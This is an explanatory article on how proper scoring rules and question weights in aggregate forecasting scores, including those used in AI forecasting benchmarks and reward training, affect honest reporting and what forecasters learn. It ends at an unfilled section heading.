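# How the weighting of questions in an aggregate score shapes what a forecaster learns

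## What does an aggregate forecasting score measure, and what does a weight do in it?

A probability forecast answers a question about the future with a number between 0 and 1. In most forecasting contests, and in most tests of AI forecasters, the question has a yes-or-no answer, a deadline and a named source that settles it. A typical question, from *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. A forecaster who answered 0.8 on July 1 would have had to wait until August 13 for the Office for National Statistics to publish the figure.

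A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a score. One score carries little information, since a forecaster who said 0.8 may have been sensible even if the answer turned out to be "no". People who compare forecasters therefore combine scores from many questions into an aggregate score, and large claims now depend on such scores. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters at the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of ten bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. Both results are based on averages over a particular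 mix of questions, and a different mix would change the numbers and sometimes the ranking.

### The Brier score and the log score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that forecasters could not game. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier complained that forecasters could do well under existing scores by "hedging" or "playing the system", which meant forecasting something other than what they thought would happen. Brier's alternative was the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, so 0.25 is the usual baseline for knowing nothing.

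The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and higher is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 on a yes and ln 0.2 = −1.61 on a no, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores −0.69. The log and Brier scores differ most near certainty, because the worst possible Brier score is 1 while the log score has no lower limit.

Published scores need some care to interpret because they use different scales. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave twice the modern score. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which introduced the forecasting language model OpenForecaster 8B, reports one set of results on a scale from −1 to 0, where a constant forecast of 0.5 scores −0.25.

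Both scores are strictly proper. By the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use, a rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. A forecaster who believes p and reports q expects a score of

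p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change the p(1 − p) term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The (q − p)² term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q = p. Someone who believes 0.7 and says 0.9 adds 0.04 to their penalty, on average.

Scores that look just as reasonable can fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that scores a forecast by the probability it gave to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest answer, about 17%, scores 0.72 on average, while an answer of 5% scores 0.80. This score is one minus the absolute error. Under absolute error, according to the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), the best report is always 0 if the forecaster's belief is below one half and 1 if it is above. Under the log score, the honest answer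 does better, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54 for 5%.

### Calibration is not accuracy

Forecasters are calibrated when events they give 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. A common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Wang and colleagues compute it by sorting forecasts into ten bins of equal width (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), finding in each bin the gap between the average forecast and the share of questions that resolved yes, and averaging the gaps:

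ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average forecast in bin b − share of yes in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b and N is the total.

A forecaster can get a perfect ECE by knowing only the base rate, the share of occasions on which the event happens. Brier's paper includes ten actual rain forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who wrote down 0.3 every time would have had perfect calibration and, on the modern scale, a Brier score of 0.21. The actual forecasts scored 0.095, less than half of that, because they put high probabilities on the wet occasions and low ones on the dry. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella would have learned only the base rate from a constant 0.3.

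Conversely, as Wang and colleagues point out, a forecaster who is good at separating questions that resolve yes from those that resolve no can have a good Brier score and still be overconfident, which matters to anyone who multiplies the probability by a cost.

A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 makes the relation exact. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets it out as follows. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Let P_k be a stated value, n_k the number of times the forecaster used it, f_k the share of those questions that resolved yes, and ō the base rate over all N questions. Then

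Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ (n_k / N)(P_k − f_k)², the squared miscalibration. Zero is best.
- Resolution = Σ (n_k / N)(f_k − ō)², how far the groups differ from the base rate. More is better.
- Uncertainty = ō(1 − ō), which depends only on the questions.

In an invented example, a forecaster answers twenty questions, half of which resolve yes. The forecaster says 90% on ten of them, of which seven resolve yes, and 10% on the other ten, of which three resolve yes. The table compares these forecasts with two alternatives on the same questions.

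| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% and 30%, same groups | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 50% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first forecaster knows something about these questions but gets no credit for it, because the penalty for overconfidence exactly cancels the gain from that knowledge. Overconfidence is easier to fix than a lack of knowledge, though. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert note that a statistical correction can always repair reliability afterward, as in the table's second row, but cannot add resolution.

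Comparing scores across question sets can mislead because the uncertainty term varies between sets. If only 5% of the questions resolve yes, a constant forecast of 5% scores 0.0475, which looks much better than 0.25 but reflects no skill in telling one question from another.

### The weighted average

Almost every aggregate score has the form

Σ wᵢS(pᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability reported on question i, yᵢ is the outcome, S is the scoring rule and wᵢ is the question's weight. Equal weights give the plain mean. Some organisers set weights openly: Metaculus displays any tournament weight other than 1.0 beside the question, and typically changes a weight when a question is highly correlated with others in the same tournament. More often nobody chooses the weights, and they follow from how someone assembled the questions or did the averaging.

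The simplest source of weight is the number of questions of each kind. Of the 287 questions in Wang and colleagues' first release, 33 come from the prediction market Polymarket, so those questions make up 11.5% of a plain average without anyone having to choose that weight. Timing also affects the weights, because only resolved questions count and quick ones resolve first. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* described this effect in ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing comparison of AI systems and people, where the resolved questions leaned towards short horizons and towards questions generated from data series. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has a stake in the comparison, but the effect of timing is hard to dispute.

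Scoring questions repeatedly can also affect their weights. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) asked for forecasts on 322 market questions at five dates each, which made 1,610 scored items and gave every question equal weight. Weights can become unequal when questions stay open for different lengths of time. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe a geopolitical tournament, run by a US intelligence research agency, in which competitors updated every forecast daily. Some questions lasted less than a week and others several months. If the organisers had averaged all the daily scores in one step, a question open for 180 days would have counted about 26 times as much as one open for 7. They averaged within each question first, which gives each daily score a weight of 1/(J × n_j), where J is the number of questions and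 n_j is the number of days that question j was open. This makes questions count equally, but a day on the 7-day question then counts about 26 times as much as a day on the 180-day one. No averaging rule can give equal weight to both questions and days unless all questions stay open for the same length of time.

Rescaling can also introduce a weight that is easy to miss. Metaculus' Baseline score rescales the log score so that a uniform guess earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100, whether the question has two possible answers or eight. A unit of log score on an eight-option question therefore counts a third as much as one on a yes-or-no question (ln 2 / ln 8). Other rescalings add no such weight. Wang and colleagues report a "Brier Index", 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which transforms the finished average and so doesn't change the order of forecasters on a shared set of questions.

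Averaging within categories first probably matters most for rankings. Suppose a test has 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, and two forecasters, A and B, get these Brier scores:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean on 90 easy questions | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Mean on 10 hard questions | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average by question | 0.066 | 0.074 |
| Average by category | 0.17 | 0.13 |

A wins when scores are averaged by question, but B wins when they are averaged by category, because each hard question then counts nine times as much as each easy one. B wins whenever a hard question counts more than 1.8 times as much. A's 0.30 is worse than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 0.5, and this happens in practice too. Wang and colleagues found that AI agents did worse on average than a constant 0.5 on about a quarter of their questions.

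The same reversal occurs in real data. ForecastBench mixes "dataset" questions, which software generates from series such as stock prices, with "market" questions from prediction platforms. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) explains that the leaderboard averages each kind separately and gives each average half the weight in the total. In the results for 2024 models in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), the dataset average covered 5,492 items and the market average 897, so each market item counted about six times as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 0.123, and Gemini 1.5 Pro came fourth with 0.134. If every item had counted equally, Gemini would have beaten Claude, with 0.154 against 0.156. The ratio is higher for the superforecasters, for whom *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) counted 57 resolved market questions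 carrying the same weight as 521 dataset questions.

Giving dataset questions and market questions half the weight each is a defensible choice. A plain average would give market questions very little weight, and the Forecasting Research Institute regards them as in some ways the better test of human-like skill, since they often call for judgment about one-off events. But the date when AI systems reach parity with superforecasters, which many people care about, depends partly on how much each kind of question counts. By the institute's account, AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, some weeks before any system ranked above them on market questions.

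Weights also affect calibration. Merkle and Hartman extended Murphy's decomposition to weighted averages, using a weighted share of yeses in each bin. Suppose a forecaster says 70% on ten questions about elections, of which nine resolve yes, and on ten about wars, of which five do. With equal weights, 14 of the 20 questions resolve yes, which matches the 70% forecast exactly. If each war question counts three times as much as each election question, the weighted share falls to 60% and the same forecasts are overconfident.

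### Two effects of a weight

Suppose a forecaster knows the weights and wants the best possible aggregate score. If the organisers fixed a question's weight w before anyone could know the outcome, reporting q instead of the forecaster's actual belief p raises the expected penalty by w(q − p)². This is smallest at q = p, so honest reporting is the best policy whether the question counts once or fifty times. The weight does change how much the forecaster gains from research. Research that would cut the expected error on a question by 0.02 improves the aggregate nine times as much when the question counts nine times, so a forecaster with limited time will become accurate on the heavily weighted questions and stay ignorant about the rest, even if every report is honest.

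A weight that depends on the outcome can reward forecasters for reporting a probability they don't believe. If questions that resolve yes count double in a long series, a forecaster who believes 50% scores best by reporting about 67%. For this reason, Metaculus insists that any unequal weights over the life of a question "be decided in advance".

The two effects can look alike from the outside, because in both cases the forecaster's numbers change when the weights change, but they need different fixes. More research won't help if the forecaster already knows better than their forecast suggests, and using a strictly proper score with fixed weights won't make up for knowledge that nobody had a reason to acquire.

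What counts as learning also depends on the forecaster. A person looks at past scores, notices which kinds of question worsened the aggregate score most, and spends more time on them. The person also has a private belief and can choose whether to report it honestly.

A fitted model, such as a regression that turns polling figures into probabilities, learns when a computer searches for the parameter values with the best average score on past questions. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) treats this as a general method of estimation, of which maximum likelihood is the version that uses the log score. If the model is too simple to get every kind of question right, the weights in the average determine which errors remain. At the extreme, a model that can output only one probability for every question will, under the Brier or log score, output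 the weighted base rate. A fitted model has no belief separate from the probability it outputs, so a weight that would tempt a person to exaggerate makes the model miscalibrated instead.

In reward training, a language model writes out some reasoning and a probability, the training program computes a reward from the score, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Whether the model holds a belief apart from its answer is much less clear than it is for a person, and developers mostly check whether the stated probabilities match what happens. The weight of each kind of question depends on the size of the reward and on how often that kind comes up. A developer who trains on 10,000 questions about share prices and 500 about elections has weighted the two topics 20 to 1, probably without thinking of it as a weighting.

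## Which weights keep honest reporting optimal?

Fixed weights leave honest reporting optimal under every strictly proper score, not only the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster believes pᵢ and reports qᵢ on question i, which has weight wᵢ. Under a score S, written so that lower is better, the expected total penalty is

Σ wᵢ[pᵢS(qᵢ, 1) + (1 − pᵢ)S(qᵢ, 0)]

Each report appears in only one term, so the forecaster can choose the reports one at a time. Strict propriety means that the bracket is smallest at qᵢ = pᵢ, and multiplying it by a positive number doesn't move the minimum. (If a weight is zero, honesty is still optimal on that question, but so is every other report.)

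Honest reporting stays optimal if the weights depend only on what is known when the forecaster reports, such as the topic, the horizon or the crowd's current forecast. The weights can also be random, as long as they reveal nothing about the outcome that the forecaster didn't already know. Organisers can easily break this condition by accident. Suppose they raise the weight from 1 to 2 for any question that makes headlines after forecasts close, and this happens to 60% of the questions that later resolve yes and 20% of those that resolve no. Questions that resolve yes then have an average weight of 1.6, compared with 1.2 for those that resolve no. A forecaster who expects this and believes the probability of yes is 50% does best by reporting 57%.

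### When the weight depends on the outcome

That 57% comes from a general formula. Let the weight be w₁ if the event happens and w₀ if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is

w₁p(1 − q)² + w₀(1 − p)q²

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives w₁p(1 − q) = w₀(1 − p)q, so the best report is

q* = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p))

The best report is also q* under the log score and every other strictly proper score. Up to a constant factor, the forecaster's weighted expected score equals the unweighted expected score of someone who believes q*, and that person does best by reporting q*. The odds for q* are the forecaster's honest odds multiplied by w₁/w₀.

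If p = 0.1, w₁ = 9 and w₀ = 1, the weights change the honest odds of 1 to 9 into 9 to 9, so the best report is 0.5. The expected weighted Brier penalty is 0.738 for the honest report of 0.1 and 0.45 for a report of 0.5.

| Belief | Best report if a yes counts double | Best report if a yes counts nine times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 90% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

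The distorted reports keep their order, so they still show which events the forecaster thinks more likely. Someone who knows the weights can also recover the belief:

p = w₀q* / (w₀q* + w₁(1 − q*))

This works only if the forecaster responded to the weights. If the forecaster honestly reported 10%, the formula with the same weights would change it to 1.2%.

Few organisers would deliberately count a yes nine times, but they can overweight yes outcomes indirectly. This can happen when they add extra examples of a rare event to a training set, or when they score only the questions that have resolved so far, since a question can resolve yes early but can't resolve no until the deadline.

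Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as rainfall or inflation, and take the form of a whole probability distribution. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, proved the corresponding theorem for these. If organisers multiply a proper score by a weight w(y) that varies with the outcome y, the product is improper. A forecaster whose believed density is g(y) gets the best expected score by reporting

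f(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫w(z)g(z)dz

which is the yes-or-no formula with more than two outcomes. The theorem applied to a method already in the literature. According to Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, the econometricians Amisano and Giacomini had proposed a log score weighted by outcome in 2007, and it favours forecasts that put too much probability on the region of interest.

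### The forecaster's dilemma

In the extreme case, w₀ = 0, forecasts count only if the event happened. Anyone who thinks the event is at all possible then does best by reporting 100%. No formula can recover the forecaster's belief from that report, because every nonzero belief leads to the same one.

People often judge forecasters this way after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. After the 2008 financial crisis, economists who had predicted it gained a reputation for foresight. If people look at forecasts only after catastrophes, Lerch and colleagues write, "always predicting calamity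 becomes a worthwhile strategy". Skilled forecasters then face the dilemma in the paper's title, because they have to choose between being honest and looking good.

Their simulation shows how badly such a test can go wrong. The quantity to be forecast is the sum of a signal and noise. It follows a standard normal distribution, and the noise contributes two thirds of its variance. One forecaster, called "perfect", knows the signal and the variance of the noise. An "unconditional" forecaster knows only the overall distribution. An "extremist" knows what the perfect forecaster knows but deliberately adds 2.5 to every forecast.

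The table gives their average scores over all 10,000 draws and over only the draws above 1.64, the top 5%. It includes the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to quantities. A forecast distribution implies a probability for every question of the form "will the value be at most z?", and the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all values of z. The log score has its sign reversed here, so lower is better for every score.

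| Forecaster | Log score, all | Log score, top 5% | CRPS, all | CRPS, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the top 5% of outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.06, but most of that is noise nobody could have foreseen. The perfect forecaster's central estimate in those cases averages only 0.69, which is about 1.4 too low, while the extremist's is only about 1.1 too high. If the signal were much stronger, the perfect forecaster would be close to the outcome even in extreme cases and would score best there too. So the dilemma is worst in fields where prediction is hard, and Lerch and colleagues suggest macroeconomics and seismology as examples.

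They found the same thing in real data. They compared four statistical models' quarterly forecasts of US GDP growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. The simplest, an autoregression, predicts a series from its own recent values. A more flexible version lets the coefficients and the size of the shocks drift over time. The flexible version did best of the four for both series, at both horizons and under both scores. Its CRPS for current-quarter GDP growth was 0.292, compared with 0.330 for the simplest model.

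Lerch and colleagues then kept only the quarters with growth below 0.1%, about a tenth of the sample. The simple model now came first, narrowly on the CRPS (0.654 against 0.659) and clearly on the log score (1.626 against 2.016). It also beat the flexible model every time on the quarters with high inflation. Every model's CRPS for inflation was worse for the current quarter than for four quarters ahead, which would imply that forecasters do better by ignoring the latest year of data.

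### Emphasising extremes without rewarding exaggeration

It is reasonable to care more about floods than about drizzle. Gneiting and Ranjan's solution, building on an idea from the 1970s, was to put the weight on the threshold z instead of on the outcome:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the value is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Each threshold is a separate yes-or-no question with a weight fixed in advance, so the score stays proper for the same reason as the weighted total at the start of this section. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) shows that when the weight is 1 above some level t and 0 below it, the score equals the ordinary CRPS computed after raising every value below t to t, in both the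 forecast and the outcome.

A forecaster who always warns of extreme outcomes now gets a worse score in quiet periods. With all the weight above 1.64, the simulation gives scores of 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist. In the economic data, the flexible model again does better than the simple one, scoring 0.052 against 0.062 for GDP growth in the current quarter.

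The same idea works for a set of yes-or-no questions. An organiser who wants to emphasise extreme inflation can give a large weight to "Will inflation exceed 8%?", as long as the weight is the same whether the answer turns out to be yes or no.

Holzmann and Klar keep the weight on the outcome but change what the organiser scores. The organiser takes the reported density p, computes the distorted version p_w = wp/∫wp, and gives the forecaster the score w(y)S(p_w, y). Because the organiser applies the distortion that the forecaster would otherwise have made, the forecaster gains nothing by distorting the report. In the earlier example with weights of 9 and 1, the forecaster reports 10% and the organiser converts it to 50% before scoring. The expected penalty is 0.45, and no other report would give a lower one. These are called outcome-weighted scores.

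When the weight is zero outside the region of interest, these scores measure only the forecast's shape within the region. Two forecasters who agree about how bad a flood would be therefore get the same score, even if one gives a flood a 1% chance and the other gives it 60%. Holzmann and Klar fix this by adding a proper score for the yes-or-no question of whether the outcome lands in the region. If both parts use log scores, the total is the censored likelihood score that Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed in 2011. This score treats all outcomes outside the region as a single outcome.

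The added term has to count whether or not the event happens. In *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather*, Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022) print a version in which a Brier term applies only when the outcome stays below the threshold. Taken literally, this makes the weight depend on the outcome again, so a forecaster could gain by calling the event almost impossible.

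The next table compares the options for a weight of 1 above a threshold and 0 below it.

| Score | Proper? | Depends on the stated chance of passing the threshold? | Depends on the forecast's shape above it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score, extreme cases only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome-weighted score | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outcome-weighted score plus a score for the event | Yes | Yes | Yes |

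None of the three proper scores depends on how the forecast spreads probability below the threshold, so a forecaster who cares only about the score has no reason to be careful there. Honest reporting is still optimal, but other reports do equally well.

Outcome-weighted scores also have a practical problem. Weather services often forecast with an ensemble, a few dozen runs of a simulation, and sometimes no run passes the threshold, so the forecast has no distribution above the threshold to score. For this reason, Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, recommends outcome-weighted scores only if the weight is positive everywhere or the events are not rare.

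### Do these scores help to identify the better forecaster?

A proper score can still require a lot of data to tell two forecasters apart. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference, and statisticians disagree about whether tests based on weighted scores have more power than tests based on unweighted ones.

Lerch and colleagues doubt that weighted scores are better at telling two forecasts apart. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if one of the two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test compares how probable each forecast made the observed data, which is equivalent to comparing their total unweighted log scores. They also ran simulations designed to favour weighted scores, in which neither forecast was exactly right and the two differed only in the upper half of the range.

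When the true distribution had thin tails, the threshold-weighted and censored scores picked the better forecast more often as the threshold rose, but when it had heavy tails, their success rate fell towards zero. With 100 observations and a very high threshold, there may be no observations above the threshold to score. These scores, which are meant for judging forecasts of extremes, then favor the forecast that gave extremes less probability.

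Holzmann and Klar reply that this is the wrong test for someone who cares only about one region, because for that person a forecast that is right only inside that region is as good as one that is right everywhere. All the forecasts in the simulations by Lerch and colleagues were correct in the lower half, so a score that ignored that half had no errors to leave out. Holzmann and Klar instead simulated two forecasts, one wrong only in the lower tail and the other wrong only in the upper tail. Ordinary scores couldn't separate them, and favoured the forecast with the correct upper tail only about 2.5% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Scores focused on the upper tail favoured it more often, at least until the threshold was so high that some of them had too little data.

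*Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the disagreement with a vase that holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue. Jim wins a car if he draws the silver ball. He thinks the vase holds one silver, four orange and one blue, while his friend Pam thinks it holds two silver, one orange and three blue. Pam's expected log score is better by about 0.2, mostly because she is right about the blue balls. But Jim is exactly right about his chance of winning, which Pam puts at twice its true value.

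De Punder and colleagues also extended the Neyman–Pearson lemma to comparing two forecasts within a region. If both forecasts are fully specified inside the region and nothing is assumed about the shape outside it, the most powerful test uses the censored likelihood score. In practice, both forecasts are usually wrong even inside the region, and then there is generally no single most powerful test.

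They also tested the scores on forecasts of stock returns, inflation and temperatures, using a procedure that discards forecasting methods until it can't distinguish the rest. On average, outcome-weighted scores without the extra term for the event kept 1.82 times as many methods as censored scores did. Adding the term lowered the ratio to 1.32 or 1.18, depending on which term they used. This is decent evidence for censoring over the other ways of focusing a score, but it doesn't show that a focused score beats an ordinary one.

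The two sides mostly answer different questions. An ordinary log score is hard to improve on for finding which forecaster is closer to the truth overall, because it uses all the data. For someone in Jim's position, it can rank the wrong forecaster higher, and more data would only make that mistake more certain. Neither kind of score can do much to make up for a shortage of extreme events.

### When the weight depends on the report

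A forecaster can also gain from misreporting if the report affects the question's weight. In the simplest case, a contest scores only forecasts above 90%. A forecaster who believes an event is 95% likely can then avoid any risk of a penalty by reporting 89%.

Focal loss is a subtler example. Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues at Facebook introduced it in 2017 to train networks that find objects in images, where most of the training examples are easy background. If r is the probability that the network gave to what turned out to be true, the focal loss is

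−(1 − r)^γ ln r

This is the negative log score multiplied by a weight that shrinks as r approaches 1, so that training concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong. A common choice for γ is 2.

The loss is improper for any γ above zero. With γ = 2, a forecaster who believes 90% has an expected loss of 0.187 if they report 90%, but 0.088 if they give the best report, 69%. For a belief of 99%, the best report is about 85%. A confident forecaster loses almost nothing when they are right, because the weight is then tiny, so nearly all of their expected loss comes from surprises. Moving towards 50% reduces both the log penalty for a surprise and the weight on it. Networks are often overconfident, so this pull towards 50% can improve their calibration in practice, but only if it happens to be about as large as the overconfidence.

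The same problem arises if the region of interest depends on the forecast. De Punder and colleagues discuss a log score whose region is the central part of each forecast's own distribution. Mitchell and Weale used this score in 2023, though not to compare forecasters. If the central part leaves out more than about 5% of the distribution, a forecaster who believes the outcome follows a standard normal distribution can improve their expected score by reporting a normal distribution with half the variance.

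It is still fine to sort forecasts by what the forecaster said, as any check of calibration must. Lerch and colleagues point out that grouping by forecast is safe, unlike grouping by outcome. It becomes a problem when the groups affect how much each forecast counts towards a score that the forecaster wants to improve.

### Dividing by a reference, or subtracting it

Raw scores depend on how predictable the questions were, so meteorologists often report a skill score instead. For the Brier score it is

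skill = 1 − (forecaster's average Brier score / reference's average Brier score)

where the reference usually forecasts the base rate every time. A perfect forecaster gets 1, and one who only matches the reference gets 0. If the reference's score is a fixed number, for instance one estimated from historical records, dividing by it changes nothing about the best report. Often, though, analysts compute the base rate from the same outcomes they are scoring. The divisor is then ō(1 − ō), where ō is the share of this set of questions that resolved yes, and every question gets a weight that depends on the outcomes.

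The effect is large with only two questions. Suppose a forecaster believes that each of two independent events has a 10% chance. If both happen or neither does, the reference forecast has no error, so the skill score would require dividing by zero and the analyst has to discard the pair. Only pairs in which exactly one event happens are scored, so the best report is 50% for each. With ten such questions, if the analyst again discards any set with identical outcomes, the best report is about 13%. With a hundred, it is about 9%, which is below the forecaster's 10% belief, because sets with no yes are very rare and each additional yes makes the divisor larger.

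In 1973, Murphy worked out how much skill scores encourage hedging. One version could encourage it considerably, while a version computed over a whole collection of forecasts generally encouraged only a little and was close to strictly proper for collections of 100 or more. Gneiting and Raftery agree that the problem fades in large samples, but they say that skill scores of this type are generally improper, and they reject a 2004 claim that the Brier version is proper. The distortion is probably too small to matter in a large tournament, but it can matter a good deal when someone computes a separate skill score for each small category of questions and then averages them.

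Subtracting the reference's score avoids the problem. Let c be any quantity that the forecaster's report can't change. The expected value of S(q, y) − c is the expected value of S(q, y) minus the expected value of c, so the same report is best with or without c. This holds even if c depends on the outcome, as the crowd's Brier score on the same question does. In the example with two questions, a forecaster scored on their own Brier score minus the reference's should report 10% on both.

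Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method of training language models by reward, uses both operations. It samples several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and then divides by the spread of those rewards. That spread can depend on the outcome.

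## Why do fair weights still change what is learned?

Weights affect what a forecaster gets right even when organisers fix every weight in advance and the forecaster reports honestly on every question. Forecasters have limited information, models have limited capacity, past questions are scarce and research takes time. When these limits keep a forecaster from being accurate about everything, the weights affect where it makes errors.

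Suppose a forecaster can't tell apart two kinds of question, A and B, and so gives every question the same probability. The event happens 90% of the time in kind A and 60% of the time in kind B. If 80 of every 100 questions are of kind A, the best single report is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. If only 20 are, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. Both reports are honest, and each is perfectly calibrated on its own mix. The table gives the expected Brier scores when a forecaster uses a report learned on one mix for the other.

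| Report | 80% kind A | 20% kind A |
|---|---|---|
| 84% on everything | 0.134 | 0.257 |
| 66% on everything | 0.167 | 0.224 |
| 90% on A, 60% on B | 0.120 | 0.210 |

Using the report from the wrong mix costs (0.84 − 0.66)² = 0.032, in either direction. That is more than twice the 0.014 that the forecaster loses on either mix by being unable to tell A from B. Someone who learned on the first mix and moved to the second would say 84% and see 66%, which looks like bad overconfidence, although their judgment hasn't changed. (This is one possible source of the hard-easy effect, the tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.)

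The example is more worrying if the organiser sets the weights than if they come from the number of questions. Suppose A and B are equally common, but the organiser counts each A question four times. The best single report is again 84%, while the forecaster's honest belief is 75%. Honest reporting is no longer optimal, even though the organiser fixed the weights in advance, because they depend on whether a question is A or B, which predicts the outcome and which the forecaster can't see. Printing the weight beside each question would solve the problem, because the forecaster could then tell A from B. A fitted model would output 84% whether the weights came from the organiser or from the number of questions.

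### A model too simple for its questions

A forecaster can also have the right information and be unable to use it. Suppose a model predicts whether a candidate will win from the candidate's lead in the polls, and the only formula it can use is a straight line. In this invented example, the true chances are 50% for a tied race, 80% for a 5-point lead and 92% for a 10-point lead, and no straight line passes through all three. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. With plenty of data and the Brier score, fitting the model means choosing the line that minimises

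Σ wᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the true probability, qᵢ is the model's forecast and wᵢ is the weight.

| Lead | True chance | Forecast with equal weights | Forecast if 5-point leads count ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 53% | 57.5% |
| 5 points | 80% | 74% | 78.5% |
| 10 points | 92% | 95% | 99.5% |

The extra weight cuts the error on 5-point leads from 6 percentage points to 1.5, but more than doubles the errors on the other two. The model is now almost certain of a win for candidates who lose 8% of the time. A user who cared only about the aggregate score would still see an improvement.

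A model with a three-parameter curve could match all three chances exactly. The sum above would then reach its minimum of zero at the same place for any positive weights. So the weights don't affect what the model learns if it can express the true probabilities, has enough data to find them, and has inputs that distinguish one kind of question from another.

With limited data, weights still matter because they affect how much noise the model picks up. Importance weighting, a common practice, gives more weight to training examples of kinds that will be more common in use, but it can make forecasts worse. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied models that can express the true probabilities, in cases where the mix of questions changes between training and use but the probability for a question with given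 features stays the same. They proved that ordinary, unweighted fitting then has the best worst-case error of any method, up to a constant factor.

Weighting hurts here because it makes the fit depend mostly on fewer examples. If 10 of 100 equally noisy examples count nine times as much as the rest, their weighted average is as noisy as a plain average of 36. When the model is misspecified, though, weighting can help more than the added noise hurts, and Ge and colleagues proved that the weighted fit is then optimal in certain worst cases.

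They also argue that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. Greater expressiveness helps with the polling example but not with A and B, where changing the mix changes the probability of a yes, given everything the forecaster can see, from 84% to 66%. A larger network with the same inputs would make the same error.

### Do large neural networks ignore weights?

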